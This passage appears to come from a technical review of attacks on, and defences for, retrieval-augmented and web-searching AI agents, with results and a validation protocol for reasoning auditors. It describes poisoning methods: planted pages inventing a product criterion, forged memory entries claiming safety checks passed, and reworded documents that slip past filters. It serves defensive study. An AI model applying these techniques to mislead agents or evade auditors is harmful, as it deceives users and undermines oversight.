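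Luo and colleagues ran 3,520 trials in an offline collection of simulated web pages covering 20 product categories, with invented brands. In each category, one product led on three of the four ordinary criteria, and the attacker promoted the one ranked third. The attacker added three pages to the 18 ordinary pages in each category, or to 6 in a sparser version. Without an attack, all three models recommended the best product every time.

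Agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top recommendation in 16 percent of runs with the fuller collection and 28 percent with the sparser one. Three pages that simply praised the product succeeded in 0 and 6 percent of runs, respectively, and adding an instruction to the model succeeded in 5 and 1 percent. When a page made a claim that the others contradicted, agents sided with the majority. No other page mentions an invented criterion, so it contradicts none of them. InceptionRAG gets past pairwise contradiction checks in a similar way.

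The agent searched for the invented measure in 72 percent of attacked runs with the fuller collection and 88 percent with the sparser one. Auditing only the follow-up searches would miss much of the problem, because in 82 percent of runs with the sparser collection, the agent found the attacker's pages about the measure in the first round, before it had read anything that could influence a query.

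The models differed most in how they used the measure. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but recommended the attacker's product in at most 7.5 percent of runs. Qwen3.8-Flash recommended the product in 47.5 percent of runs with the sparser collection. An auditor should therefore check which criterion decided the ranking and who proposed it, which is much more informative than whether a report mentions the measure. The researchers ran all three models with thinking mode off, so models that reason at length might behave differently.

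The table shows how four defences performed with Qwen and DeepSeek, combining both collections. All figures are percentages, from 160 runs each.

| Defence | Best product chosen, no attack | Best product chosen, under attack | Attacker's product chosen | Runs that searched for the invented measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 73.1 | 20.0 | 75.6 |
| Injection detection | 100.0 | 73.1 | 20.0 | 75.6 |
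| Query anchoring | 100.0 | 75.0 | 20.0 | 54.4 |
| Verification prompt | 86.2 | 66.2 | 8.8 | 56.9 |
| Provenance tagging | 100.0 | 78.1 | 15.0 | 74.4 |

Injection detection looks for text written to command the model. It removed every page that contained such text and no ordinary pages, but the agenda-seeding pages contain no such text.

The verification prompt is an instruction to cross-check sources and rely only on claims that several independent sources support. It more than halved the attack's success rate, partly because the agent more often gave no top recommendation. This happened in 12.5 percent of clean runs and 22.5 percent of attacked runs. Under attack, the agent chose the best product less often with the prompt than with no defence.

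### Keeping queries close to the question

Query anchoring compares each follow-up query with the user's original question and drops those that are too different. The idea comes from *FORGE* (Luo et al., 2026), which describes an attack on the planning of research agents. In its worked example, a user asks about commercial nuclear fusion, and five planted documents lead the agent towards a subtask on the supposed dominance of sonofusion. Anchoring rejected the subtask and lowered the PRISM score, where lower is better for the defender, from 0.48 to 0.27. *FORGE* also reports that anchoring cut the infection rate from 38.5 to 18.3 percent in a defence test of only ten queries.

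In their own experiment, Luo and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each follow-up query was to the question. They set the threshold to discard the least similar tenth of follow-up queries in clean runs. This threshold caught only 39 percent of the queries that named the invented measure. Those queries had a median similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.60 for ordinary follow-ups, but the two groups overlapped heavily, so a stricter threshold would have discarded many more ordinary queries.

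Clean runs also move away from the original question. To answer the question about the roller coaster Lost Gravity, an agent has to search for Mack Rides, which the question doesn't mention. An anchoring filter could rate that query as more suspicious than a search for a made-up measure of power stations. The agents in this test wrote four to six follow-up queries per run, so if the filter wrongly drops each one with an independent probability of 10 percent, 34 to 47 percent of clean runs lose at least one. Losing a query did no harm when the agent was comparing products that many pages described, but on a multi-hop question, that query might be the only way to find the answer.

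Luo and colleagues propose provenance tagging, which uses a query's history instead of its wording. If the agent searches for a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far, the system labels the pages found through that search as coming from a single source. The agent must not let a criterion supported only by such pages decide its conclusion. The reasoning is sound because pages found by searching for a term will naturally mention it, so they aren't independent evidence that it matters.

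The benefit was small because only 21 percent of attacked runs triggered a tag. Luo and colleagues found almost no other tests of this kind in their survey. They also tried an attacker who knew about the tagging and introduced the measure on two sites, and tagging then reduced the attack's success rate only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent. Counting sites has the same weakness here as counting sources for a premise.

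The rate of false tags was low, at 3.8 percent, but it might be higher for multi-hop questions. In those, an agent often learns a name such as Mack Rides from a single page and then has to search for it. The rule would tag that search too, even though it is legitimate.

### From exposure to recovery

A televised consumer investigation in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, built a benchmark called HAE-GEO around the same problem. It records where in a run the agent goes wrong, using five states:

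- **Exposure:** the agent sees a search result or page from the attacker that names the fake brand.
- **Adoption:** before its final answer, the agent writes something that treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim in its favour.
- **Verification:** the agent searches for independent evidence about the brand and then opens a page it hasn't seen before, from a source other than the attacker.
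- **Endorsement:** the final answer recommends the brand, even weakly.
- **Recovery:** after adopting the brand, the agent verifies and then does not endorse it.

The main measures are

fooled rate = (runs with exposure and endorsement) ÷ (runs with exposure)

verification yield = (runs with exposure and verification) ÷ (runs with exposure)

post-adoption recovery = (runs with recovery) ÷ (runs with exposure, adoption and later verification)

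If an agent sees the fake brand in 60 of 120 runs and recommends it in 15 of those 60, its fooled rate is 25 percent. Dividing by the 60 exposed runs rather than all 120 keeps an agent from looking robust merely because its searches missed the fake brand.

Ten models answered 120 shopping questions at each of three levels of poisoning. The false claim stayed the same across levels, but its presentation became more persuasive. Level 1 stated the claim directly, level 2 placed it in natural-looking reviews and guides, and level 3 added apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The collection held 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted ones per level. Each agent could take up to ten rounds of searching and reading, with either an ordinary prompt or one that warned it to be careful.

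| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled rate, ordinary prompt (average of the ten models) | 43% | 48% | 51% |
| Fooled rate, cautious prompt | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Verification yield, cautious prompt | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Recovery after adoption and verification, cautious prompt | 9 of 11 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |

With the ordinary prompt, the verification yield was only about 2 percent. The cautious prompt raised the yield at every level but helped some models far more than others. At level 1, Kimi-K3's fooled rate fell from 37.5 to 10.9 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 33.3 percent. The cautious prompt also added an average of 1.8 searches or page views per question and increased token use by about a quarter.

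Bi and colleagues conclude that prompting increases verification but rarely turns it into recovery. The last row of the table suggests emphasizing instead that agents rarely went back to check a claim they had already adopted, but usually recovered when they did. Of the 23 runs in which an agent adopted the brand and later verified it, 17 recovered.

Recovery looks even better on a second measure, in which a model acting as judge scored how well agents corrected themselves, from 0 to 2, in every run where it could detect that they had adopted a false claim. Weighted by the number of runs, the average rises from about 0.6 with the ordinary prompt to 1.3 with the cautious one, over 331 runs. The two measures can differ because the strict one requires the agent to open a new page, while an agent may also drop a brand after noticing a conflict in what it has already read. Some models here seem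 to notice a problem without acting on it, which Cordon-MAS also describes. GLM-4.7-Flash scored only 0.19 with the cautious prompt, while Kimi-K3 scored 1.89.

The strict measure also depends on what the agent writes down. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no text between its searches and its final answer, so Bi and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had adopted a claim and then recovered. Most of the other states rely on labels identifying the attacker's pages, which a live auditor wouldn't have. The auditor could still use the trajectory to find claims the agent accepted and never looked up again, and require a check before releasing the answer.

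HAE-GEO also compares each model with its explicit reasoning switched on and off, which the InceptionRAG tests did not do. With the ordinary prompt, reasoning lowered the fooled rate from 47.8 to 38.1 percent for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3 to 34.2 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. It also lowered the rate with the cautious prompt. These results are evidence against a general rule that better reasoning makes systems easier to fool. They don't show whether reasoning would help against InceptionRAG, because HAE-GEO's pages state the false claim directly instead of leaving the model to deduce it.

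### Checks that remember earlier steps

An auditor could inspect every query and page as it arrives. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, show why repeated inspections may add little if each one starts from scratch. Suppose a filter catches 60 percent of planted pages and the agent's system applies it at five points. If its errors were independent, it would catch 99 percent (1 − 0.4⁵), but if the text is much the same each time and the filter always gives the same result, it still catches 60 percent.

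One remedy is a separate model that checks the user's request, the agent's choice of tool, the retrieved passages, the tools' output and the final answer. It can approve, clean or refuse each one, and it carries a running summary of anything suspicious from one check to the next. In tests with planted text documents, this reduced attack success from 76.5 to 15.7 percent. Removing the summary raised attack success by 26.4 points, and checking only the final answer raised it by 13.6 points.

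Those documents tried to override the system's instructions or change the model's persona, so they were easier to recognise as hostile than a false fact or a new buying criterion. The system also did much worse against attacks that led the agent to choose a plausible but wrong tool, reducing their success by a factor of only 1.29. Still, an auditor seems to need a memory of earlier steps to spot agenda seeding. It has to know which page introduced the measure, that the agent then searched for it, and that the ranking later depended on it.

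### Forged records of past work

Some agents keep their own reasoning between sessions and treat it as a record of work already done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can write to this memory. The attacker forges entries in which the agent, or another part of the system, has already completed a safety check. An agent that imports patient records might then skip validation because a forged entry records that the data have passed.

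This attack succeeded in all 50 trials with the medical agent on each of three models. It succeeded about half the time with a question-answering agent and a shopping agent, perhaps because both had other evidence to use in their decisions. A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for entries that deviate from the majority, stopped none of the attacks on the medical agent, because the attacker had planted enough entries to form the majority.

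Karamchandani and colleagues propose a filter called the Reasoning Guard, which examines an entry before the system stores it. It looks for five signs of forgery:

1. The entry claims to be the agent's own reasoning but came from an outside source.
2. It cites more earlier runs than the memory contains.
3. It is crowded with phrases typical of forged entries.
4. It claims a perfect record over many runs.
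5. Its format resembles that of known forgeries.

Each sign gets a score from 0 to 1, and the forgery score is

*F* = 0.2 × (*s₁* + *s₂* + *s₃* + *s₄* + *s₅*)

The guard rejects an entry if *F* is above 0.5. An entry that scores 1 on three signs and 0 on the others gets 0.6, so it is rejected. When the guard was used with other filters, attack success fell to zero for the medical and shopping agents and to 6 percent for the question-answering agent. The filters rejected none of 326 genuine entries, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 1 percent on similar material.

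The result is weaker than it looks because the researchers wrote the list of suspicious phrases by studying their own attack. When they tested the guard against an attacker who knew the patterns and reworded the entries, it gave no significant protection. They suggest having a language model judge the meaning of each entry instead.

Checking the claim itself may be better. An auditor often has no trustworthy source for a statement about the world, but a deployer can keep its own log of what the agent did. If a memory entry records that the agent validated a batch of records and the log shows no validation, the entry is false, however it is worded. The log must be stored where neither the agent nor its tools can write to it. For a step such as validating data before an import, a deployer could also have ordinary code repeat the check every time. Karamchandani and colleagues object that always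 repeating past work defeats the purpose of memory. This is a fair objection for time-consuming research but less persuasive for a quick safety check.

### What a log of queries reveals

A record of an agent's searches can help an auditor, but it can also help someone spy on the user. Suppose a company's research agent looks up a smaller firm's patents, then the merger rules in its industry, then the shareholdings of its founders. Each query is unremarkable, but together they suggest a takeover, and search providers routinely see such sequences.

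MosaicLeaks, a 2026 benchmark by Gurung and colleagues, tests whether an agent's search queries leak private information. Its 1,001 multi-hop tasks combine a company's private documents with the public web. According to Luo and colleagues, a model that saw only the agent's queries could infer the purpose of the research, the answers to private questions and claims in the private documents. Agents that did better at the tasks tended to put more context into their queries and so revealed more. Filtering each query separately for confidential text would miss what the queries reveal together. Gurung and colleagues instead propose penalizing the agent during training for queries that increase the leak.

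An auditor that looks up each premise on the open web can leak private information, because it sends more queries, and these may state the private claims more plainly than the agent's own searches did. Using a local copy of an encyclopedia would avoid the leak, but only for the premises it covers. The deployer also has to protect the stored trajectories, since anyone who obtains them gets the queries, the pages and the agent's conclusions together.

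## Building and validating a reasoning auditor

Anyone building a reasoning auditor needs examples in which the bad reasoning is already marked, both to measure how often the auditor is wrong and, for some auditors, to train it. Most of the large labelled collections come from mathematics, where one might expect errors to be easy to mark.

### Who decides that a step is wrong

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 mathematics solutions written by 12 language models and had experts with doctoral-level training mark the earliest error in each. Three experts marked every solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three agreed. This removed about 30 percent of solutions.

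Among the solutions that the team kept, the first three experts agreed on 80 to 96 percent of the correct ones but only 48 to 67 percent of the faulty ones, with less agreement on harder problems. Agreement across all solutions was lower, because the team had removed the most disputed ones. The team also gave the experts reference solutions, because the experts hesitated too much without them. People labeling answers about a company's private files may have no such reference.

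The labelled dataset closest to RAG is REVEAL, from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). Language models answered general-knowledge questions step by step, and annotators judged separately whether each step followed from the earlier ones and whether Wikipedia paragraphs supported it. Agreement between annotators was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 18 percent of the answers, there was at least one step for which no three of the five annotators chose the same label. Annotators often disagreed about how much general knowledge a reader may add to a passage and still count it as support.

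Builders also have to decide how to label the steps after an error. Zheng and colleagues label only the earliest error, because a later step can follow the rules correctly while using a wrong number. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that depends on a mistake as a mistake. The table applies both labeling rules, and REVEAL's, to the false deduction about the World Cup.

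| Rule | Argentina won the 2016 Olympics | The same team won both | Argentina won the 2018 World Cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Earliest error | No label | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Error | Error | Error |
| REVEAL | Contradicted by Wikipedia | Contradicted by Wikipedia | Follows from the earlier steps |

REVEAL's rule suits a RAG auditor best because it separates validity from soundness. A checker trained under the Hard2Verify rule would learn to reject the last step but not to locate the error in the two premises.

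Long agent runs are harder to label. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model proposed where each run went wrong, and one of four research team members confirmed, corrected or discarded the proposal. Because each run had only one annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also saw a model's suggestions, for runs that averaged 29 steps on customer-service tasks and 120 on programming tasks. These suggestions save a lot of reading, but they may bias annotators towards accepting them, and the labels are then used to test similar models. The annotators also knew that each run had failed, which a live auditor doesn't know.

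*SearchAuditor* assigns each run exactly one root cause. If the error began with a search result, annotators mark the query if it was faulty, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the evidence. An agent fooled by InceptionRAG may have written a sensible query and understood both planted passages correctly, which leaves annotators no obvious step to mark. Because they can mark only one root cause, they also can't record two false premises.

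When annotators label errors in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), they leave out failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later fixed. This rule is worth copying because a checker trained without it would probably flag a lot of ordinary research.

Builders have tried to avoid this labour by generating labels automatically, usually from whether the final answer was right. Kim and colleagues object that this rewards a flawed search that happens to reach the right answer. Faulty steps behind right answers are more common on harder problems. In ProcessBench, 3.5 percent of the grade-school solutions with right answers contained a faulty step, compared with about half in the hardest set. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a checker trained on automatic labels did very badly at finding errors in ProcessBench, while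 the best checker had learned from a large number of labelled steps. In mathematics, builders can also use proof-checking software, as in *LeanPRM* (2026), but such software cannot confirm factual claims, such as that *Reply 1988* has 20 episodes.

### What the benchmarks show about checkers

Pandit and colleagues spent more than 500 hours of expert time labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. The solutions came from strong models, so the mistakes were subtler than those in ProcessBench. A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 37.3 on these solutions, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench.

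Pandit and colleagues measured each checker's accuracy on good steps and on bad steps, then reported the average and harmonic mean of the two rates. The rates themselves can be calculated from those two figures. GPT-4.1 passed about 98 percent of good steps but caught only 14 percent of bad ones. Weak checkers generally showed the same pattern, passing nearly every step. GPT-5's rates were about 94 and 79 percent, with the lower rate probably for bad steps. It did less well at identifying the first error, averaging 70.6 percent. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks.

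Skill at solving problems doesn't seem to carry over to checking, so the model that answers best may not audit best. *LeanPRM* describes a small model whose training raised its accuracy at solving problems from 30.0 to 47.5 percent. As a checker, it stayed within a point of the untrained model on one benchmark and got worse on all the others. Models trained specifically to check improved a lot. One with 4 billion parameters went from 48.2 to 74.7 percent.

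Checkers also reject good reasoning that looks unfamiliar. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested models on linear equations, for which software can label every step exactly. Models that judged standard solutions well often misjudged valid but unusual ones. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of a model sometimes made this worse, because the model repeated the same mistake.

These results provide little evidence about how well checkers handle retrieved documents. REVEAL uses such documents, but it tests only models from 2023 or earlier as checkers and plants nothing in the evidence.

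### Errors that the builder plants

A builder can avoid disputes over labels by inserting errors into correct derivations. If a researcher changes 20 episodes to 16, everyone knows which step is wrong. PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark, uses a language model to insert errors this way. Pandit and colleagues warn that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own, so they used only natural mistakes.

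Planted documents are more realistic for corpus poisoning, because attackers plant documents too. But the builder then knows only which documents are poisoned, not whether they changed the answer. The system may never retrieve them, may retrieve and ignore them, or may have answered wrongly even without them. To find out, the builder has to ask the same question with the planted documents removed.

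The success of a poisoning attack depends as much on the surrounding collection as on the attack itself. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five standard question sets and on versions with more texts that contain the right answer. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 62 percent of the time with the standard collection, 11 percent with a moderate number of extra texts and 3 percent with many. The success rate of one of the strongest attacks fell from 88 to 50 and then 20 percent.

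They reasonably conclude that plentiful correct text is itself a simple defence, but most of the effect seems to come from retrieval. The retrieval score for PoisonedRAG's texts fell from 0.96 to 0.19, so the model usually didn't see them. An auditor tested on the largest collection would face few real attacks and could appear effective even if it did nothing. Its detection rate should count only questions for which the retriever returned the planted material, and for a split attack that means every part of it.

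The benchmark also covers seven defences. Those that try to detect poisoned texts had a negligible effect on most attacks, and those that combine detection with other measures did better but gave only partial protection. The benchmark predates InceptionRAG and doesn't include an attack that splits a deduction across passages.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one question in 1,000 meets a successful poisoning attempt, and an auditor catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of clean questions. Out of 100,000 questions, 100 are poisoned and 99,900 are clean. The auditor raises

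100 × 0.90 = 90 correct alarms

99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995 false alarms

so the share of alarms that are right is

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 1.8 percent

An operator who withheld every flagged answer would lose thousands of good answers to stop 90 bad ones. A person reviewing the alarms would find a real attack in about one of every 56 and might well stop paying attention.

The table shows the same calculation with rates from two detectors described earlier. HoG-GRAG checks for rival answers at each hop, and RevPRAG examines the model's activations. The HoG-GRAG row uses the best figures from its published ranges, and the RevPRAG row uses its HotpotQA results with Llama3-8B.

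| Detector | Poisoned questions caught | Clean questions flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 5% | 1.8% |
| HoG-GRAG | 83% | 6% | 1.4% |
| RevPRAG | 97.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| What it takes for half the alarms to be right | 90% | 0.09% | 50% |

In the example, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90 to 100 percent would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent.

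Honest multi-hop questions raise the false alarm rate for several reasons. They have more steps that can trigger a false alarm, and their passages depend on each other just as a planted pair does, so filters like ZKIP may mistake them for planted ones. A supporting passage may also look insufficient by itself. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 21 were true, so an auditor that treated "unsupported" as "false" would have been wrong on about half of them. In 13 of the 21, the passage was relevant, but a reader needed further reasoning or general knowledge to see the support.

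A single overall false alarm rate can hide differences between question types. Suppose an auditor wrongly flags 3 percent of simple questions and 13 percent of multi-hop ones. On a test set with 20 percent multi-hop questions, its false alarm rate is 5 percent. At a research firm where 60 percent of questions are multi-hop, the rate would be 9 percent, and only 1 percent of alarms would be correct.

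A low share of correct alarms is tolerable if an alarm only triggers another check. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag 81 real attacks and about 250 false alarms, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a question with an unusual chain of evidence is likely to cause errors in both checks.

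Operators can also look for clusters of alarms, since attackers pick targets and poisoned questions aren't spread evenly. If one in ten questions about a certain product is poisoned, two-thirds of the example auditor's alarms about that product are correct. Grouping alarms by the documents behind the flagged answers would help a reviewer find these clusters, although a popular, accurate document would collect some false alarms too.

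### The auditor reads the same passages

A model that judges reasoning against the retrieved passages has to read those passages, including anything an attacker wrote in them. Using several different models doesn't remove this problem. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had models from three companies answer from the same retrieved passages and vote. When almost all the passages were poisoned, the models' average agreement was 0.96 while the attack succeeded about 99 percent of the time. The system searches again if the models disagree, but it doesn't do so when the poison leads all three to the same wrong answer.

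Mohanty and colleagues conclude that models become independent when they are given separate evidence, as in RobustRAG, and not when they come from different vendors. A reasoning auditor can't fully separate the evidence, because multi-hop answers depend on reading passages together, but it can still check the premises against a source the attacker can't edit.

Persuasive reasoning can mislead judges even without a planted document. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that false proofs in formal-sounding language easily deceive language models, particularly in areas of mathematics the models don't know well. A judge of answers from private files has a similar problem, because it has little knowledge of its own to check a confident claim against.

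The paper's remedy was a stricter judge that checks one step at a time and traces the source of any outside knowledge in it. In tests on these deceptive examples, the judge rejected every invalid proof. It rechecks each flagged step before confirming the fault, to avoid rejecting good proofs over trivial matters. In a RAG auditor, this recheck would reduce false alarms but also expose the judge to the attacker's text again, so a builder should measure both effects. Even this judge would accept InceptionRAG's deduction, which contains no invalid step.

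### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Defences usually do much better against older attacks, which weren't designed to evade them. Tests of AVFilter and the Reasoning Guard both showed this, and *TriShieldRAG* has the clearest example so far.

The system has three layers, which screen each document, score how far to trust each retrieved passage, and take the vote among three models. With 100 Natural Questions targets and five planted documents for each, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 79 to 1 percent. Mohanty and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had read the description of the first layer. They made a minor change to the documents without altering the false claims, and all 500 they tested passed the screen. With this change, attacks succeeded 62 percent of the time with the defence and 56 percent without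 it. On HotpotQA, they succeeded 85 percent of the time with the defence and 86 percent without it.

The change lowered the attack's success rate against an undefended system from 79 to 56 percent. But the attacker used neither optimisation nor access to the retriever, so a more determined attacker could probably do better.

The remaining layers failed because of an assumption about numbers. The trust score favours passages that share vocabulary with the rest of the retrieved set. Mohanty and colleagues had reasoned that honest passages would win this comparison as long as they were the majority, which puts the limit at a poisoned share of 0.5. The limits they measured were:

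| Collection | Share of planted passages at which they start to look more consistent than honest ones |
|---|---|
| Predicted for all collections | 0.50 |
| Natural Questions | 0.21 |
| HotpotQA | 0.25 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.56 |

Planted passages that support the same claim share more wording than genuine passages by different authors. When the system retrieves five passages, one planted passage is a share of 0.2, already close to the limit on Natural Questions. Attacks succeeded 13 percent of the time with one planted passage and 42 percent with two. MS-MARCO differs because its genuine passages are short web snippets with many repeated phrases.

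The researchers proposed a formula for the limit and predicted its value for the other two collections before measuring them. The prediction held for HotpotQA but failed for MS-MARCO, so they rejected the formula. A deployer would have to measure the limit on its own documents and remeasure it as the collection changes.

The paper also reports a leak in its experiment. The planted documents carried a source label that marked them as poisoned, and the trust score used that label. This gave honest documents with an ordinary label an advantage of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real attackers don't label their documents as poisoned, so the failures above may understate the problem.

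Few studies test for such weaknesses. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for web-searching agents and related systems. Only 14 tested any defence, and almost none of those tested it against an attacker who had adapted to it. The studies used more than ten incompatible measures of success, on collections of anywhere from a few pages to more than 70,000, so their results can hardly be compared. The review leaves out most work on RAG over closed collections, where the proportions may differ.

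Mohanty and colleagues point out that other areas of machine learning have had the same problem. In one well-known review of nine defences from a single conference, seven relied on a side effect that hid their weaknesses, and attacks designed for them got past them. There is no obvious reason why a reasoning auditor would be an exception. Its designer should assume that attackers will learn what it checks, for example from a published method or an open-source release.

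### The cost of checking

The most informative audits are also the slowest. Removing each of ten retrieved passages in turn takes ten extra runs per question, or a million runs for the 100,000 questions in the example. If this test caught 90 of the 100 attacks, it would take about 11,000 runs per attack caught.

Screening questions first greatly reduces the number of model calls needed. If a single call screens every question with the error rates above, and only the flagged questions get the ten extra runs, the total is about 151,000 calls. If the screen and the audit each catch 90 percent of attacks independently, together they find 81 attacks, at about 1,900 calls each. The screen misses nine attacks that the audit would have caught.

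Delay depends on the order of the work as well as the amount. A deployer can run the ten removals in parallel, so the user might wait only about as long as one more answer takes. A checker that approves each step before the model writes the next one adds its delay at every step. In the agenda-seeding experiment, scanning every page for hidden instructions alone raised token use per research run by about 69 percent.

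An attacker can make a model use more reasoning tokens. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one passage per question containing an unresolvable contradiction. They tested five commercial reasoning models on 200 questions from each of two multi-hop datasets. The models wrote between 5.32 and 24.72 times as many reasoning tokens as before. On HotpotQA, GPT-5.1's average rose from 447 tokens to 3,376, and Qwen-Plus's rose from 2,252 to 55,665.

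Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset, so an operator who checked only the answers would notice nothing wrong until they saw the bill.

The attacks targeted models that answer questions, and nobody has reported the same test on an auditor. An auditor may well be more vulnerable because it has to look for contradictions. The natural protection is to limit how long it may reason, but the builder then has to decide how to treat unfinished audits. If they count as passes, an attacker can disable the auditor by making it reach the limit. If they count as failures, an attacker can block answers on any subject. Falling back on a simpler defence, such as answering from each passage alone, avoids both outcomes but loses some multi-hop answers.

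### A validation protocol

None of the tests so far would be enough on its own for a deployer to decide whether to trust an auditor. A convincing test would combine the following parts.

1. **Paired collections.** Run every question twice, with the same model and retriever, on two copies of a collection that differ only in the planted documents. Repeat the runs, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. Use at least one collection where correct texts are plentiful and one where they are scarce. For web agents, use a saved copy of the web so that other teams can repeat the test. Strip out file names, source labels and anything else that would give the planted documents away.
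2. **Honest multi-hop controls.** For every planted deduction, include an honest one of the same shape, such as two passages joined by a shared name. HotpotQA can supply two-hop questions, and *Omanic* (2026) has a set with exactly four hops. Some controls should use private or invented facts, so that neither the model nor the auditor can rely on memory. Others should be clean questions that the system gets wrong, since detectors tend to look better when testers leave these out.
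3. **Attack types held out from development.** Build the auditor with some kinds of attack and test it on others. A team might develop it on direct false claims and on weak evidence that adds up, then test it on split deductions, invented buying criteria and true documents about a different question. New wording of a familiar attack doesn't count as a new type.
4. **An adaptive attacker.** Give a separate team a full description of the auditor and a fixed budget of documents, queries and time. Let the team change its approach after each failure. Publish the budget with the result, because a success rate means little without it. The team should also try to waste the auditor's time and to make it reject good answers.
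5. **A simple competitor.** Run RAGDefender, isolation with a vote, or another defence that doesn't inspect reasoning on the same questions. Set both to lose the same share of good answers before comparing how many attacks they stop.

If an auditor raises no false alarms on *n* clean questions, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95 percent confidence. In the earlier example, half the alarms would be right at a false-alarm rate of 0.09 percent. To show that the rate is below that level, a tester needs about 3,300 clean questions with no false alarms. HoG-GRAG's test used 300 clean questions per dataset.

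Tran and colleagues list accuracy, word overlap with the right answer and attack success rate as the usual measures of how well a RAG system's answers hold up. None of them shows whether an auditor's alarms were justified. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the cost, along with results when nobody is attacking. For a reasoning auditor, that means at least these figures:

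| What to report | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of questions flagged, among those where the poison reached the model and changed the answer |
| False alarms | Share of clean questions flagged, separately for one, two and more hops |
| Changed answers | On the poisoned copy, the shares that end in the attacker's answer, another wrong answer, no answer and the right answer, with and without the auditor |
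| Lost utility | Share of clean questions that the system answers correctly without the auditor but not with it |
| Cost | Extra calls, tokens and waiting time, on clean and poisoned questions, and the share of audits that hit their limit |

For agents, the process measures from HAE-GEO, such as verification and recovery, would show where in a run the auditor helped.

These figures have to stay separate because they can move in different directions. Suppose the auditor reduces the number of poisoned questions that end in the attacker's answer from 500 in 1,000 to 100, so attack success falls from 50 to 10 percent. If 300 of the 400 questions no longer ending in the attacker's answer now get no answer and 100 get the right one, the auditor has mostly turned wrong answers into refusals. A hospital might accept that, but a shopping site might not, especially if the auditor also withholds 60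 of every 1,000 good answers when nobody is attacking.
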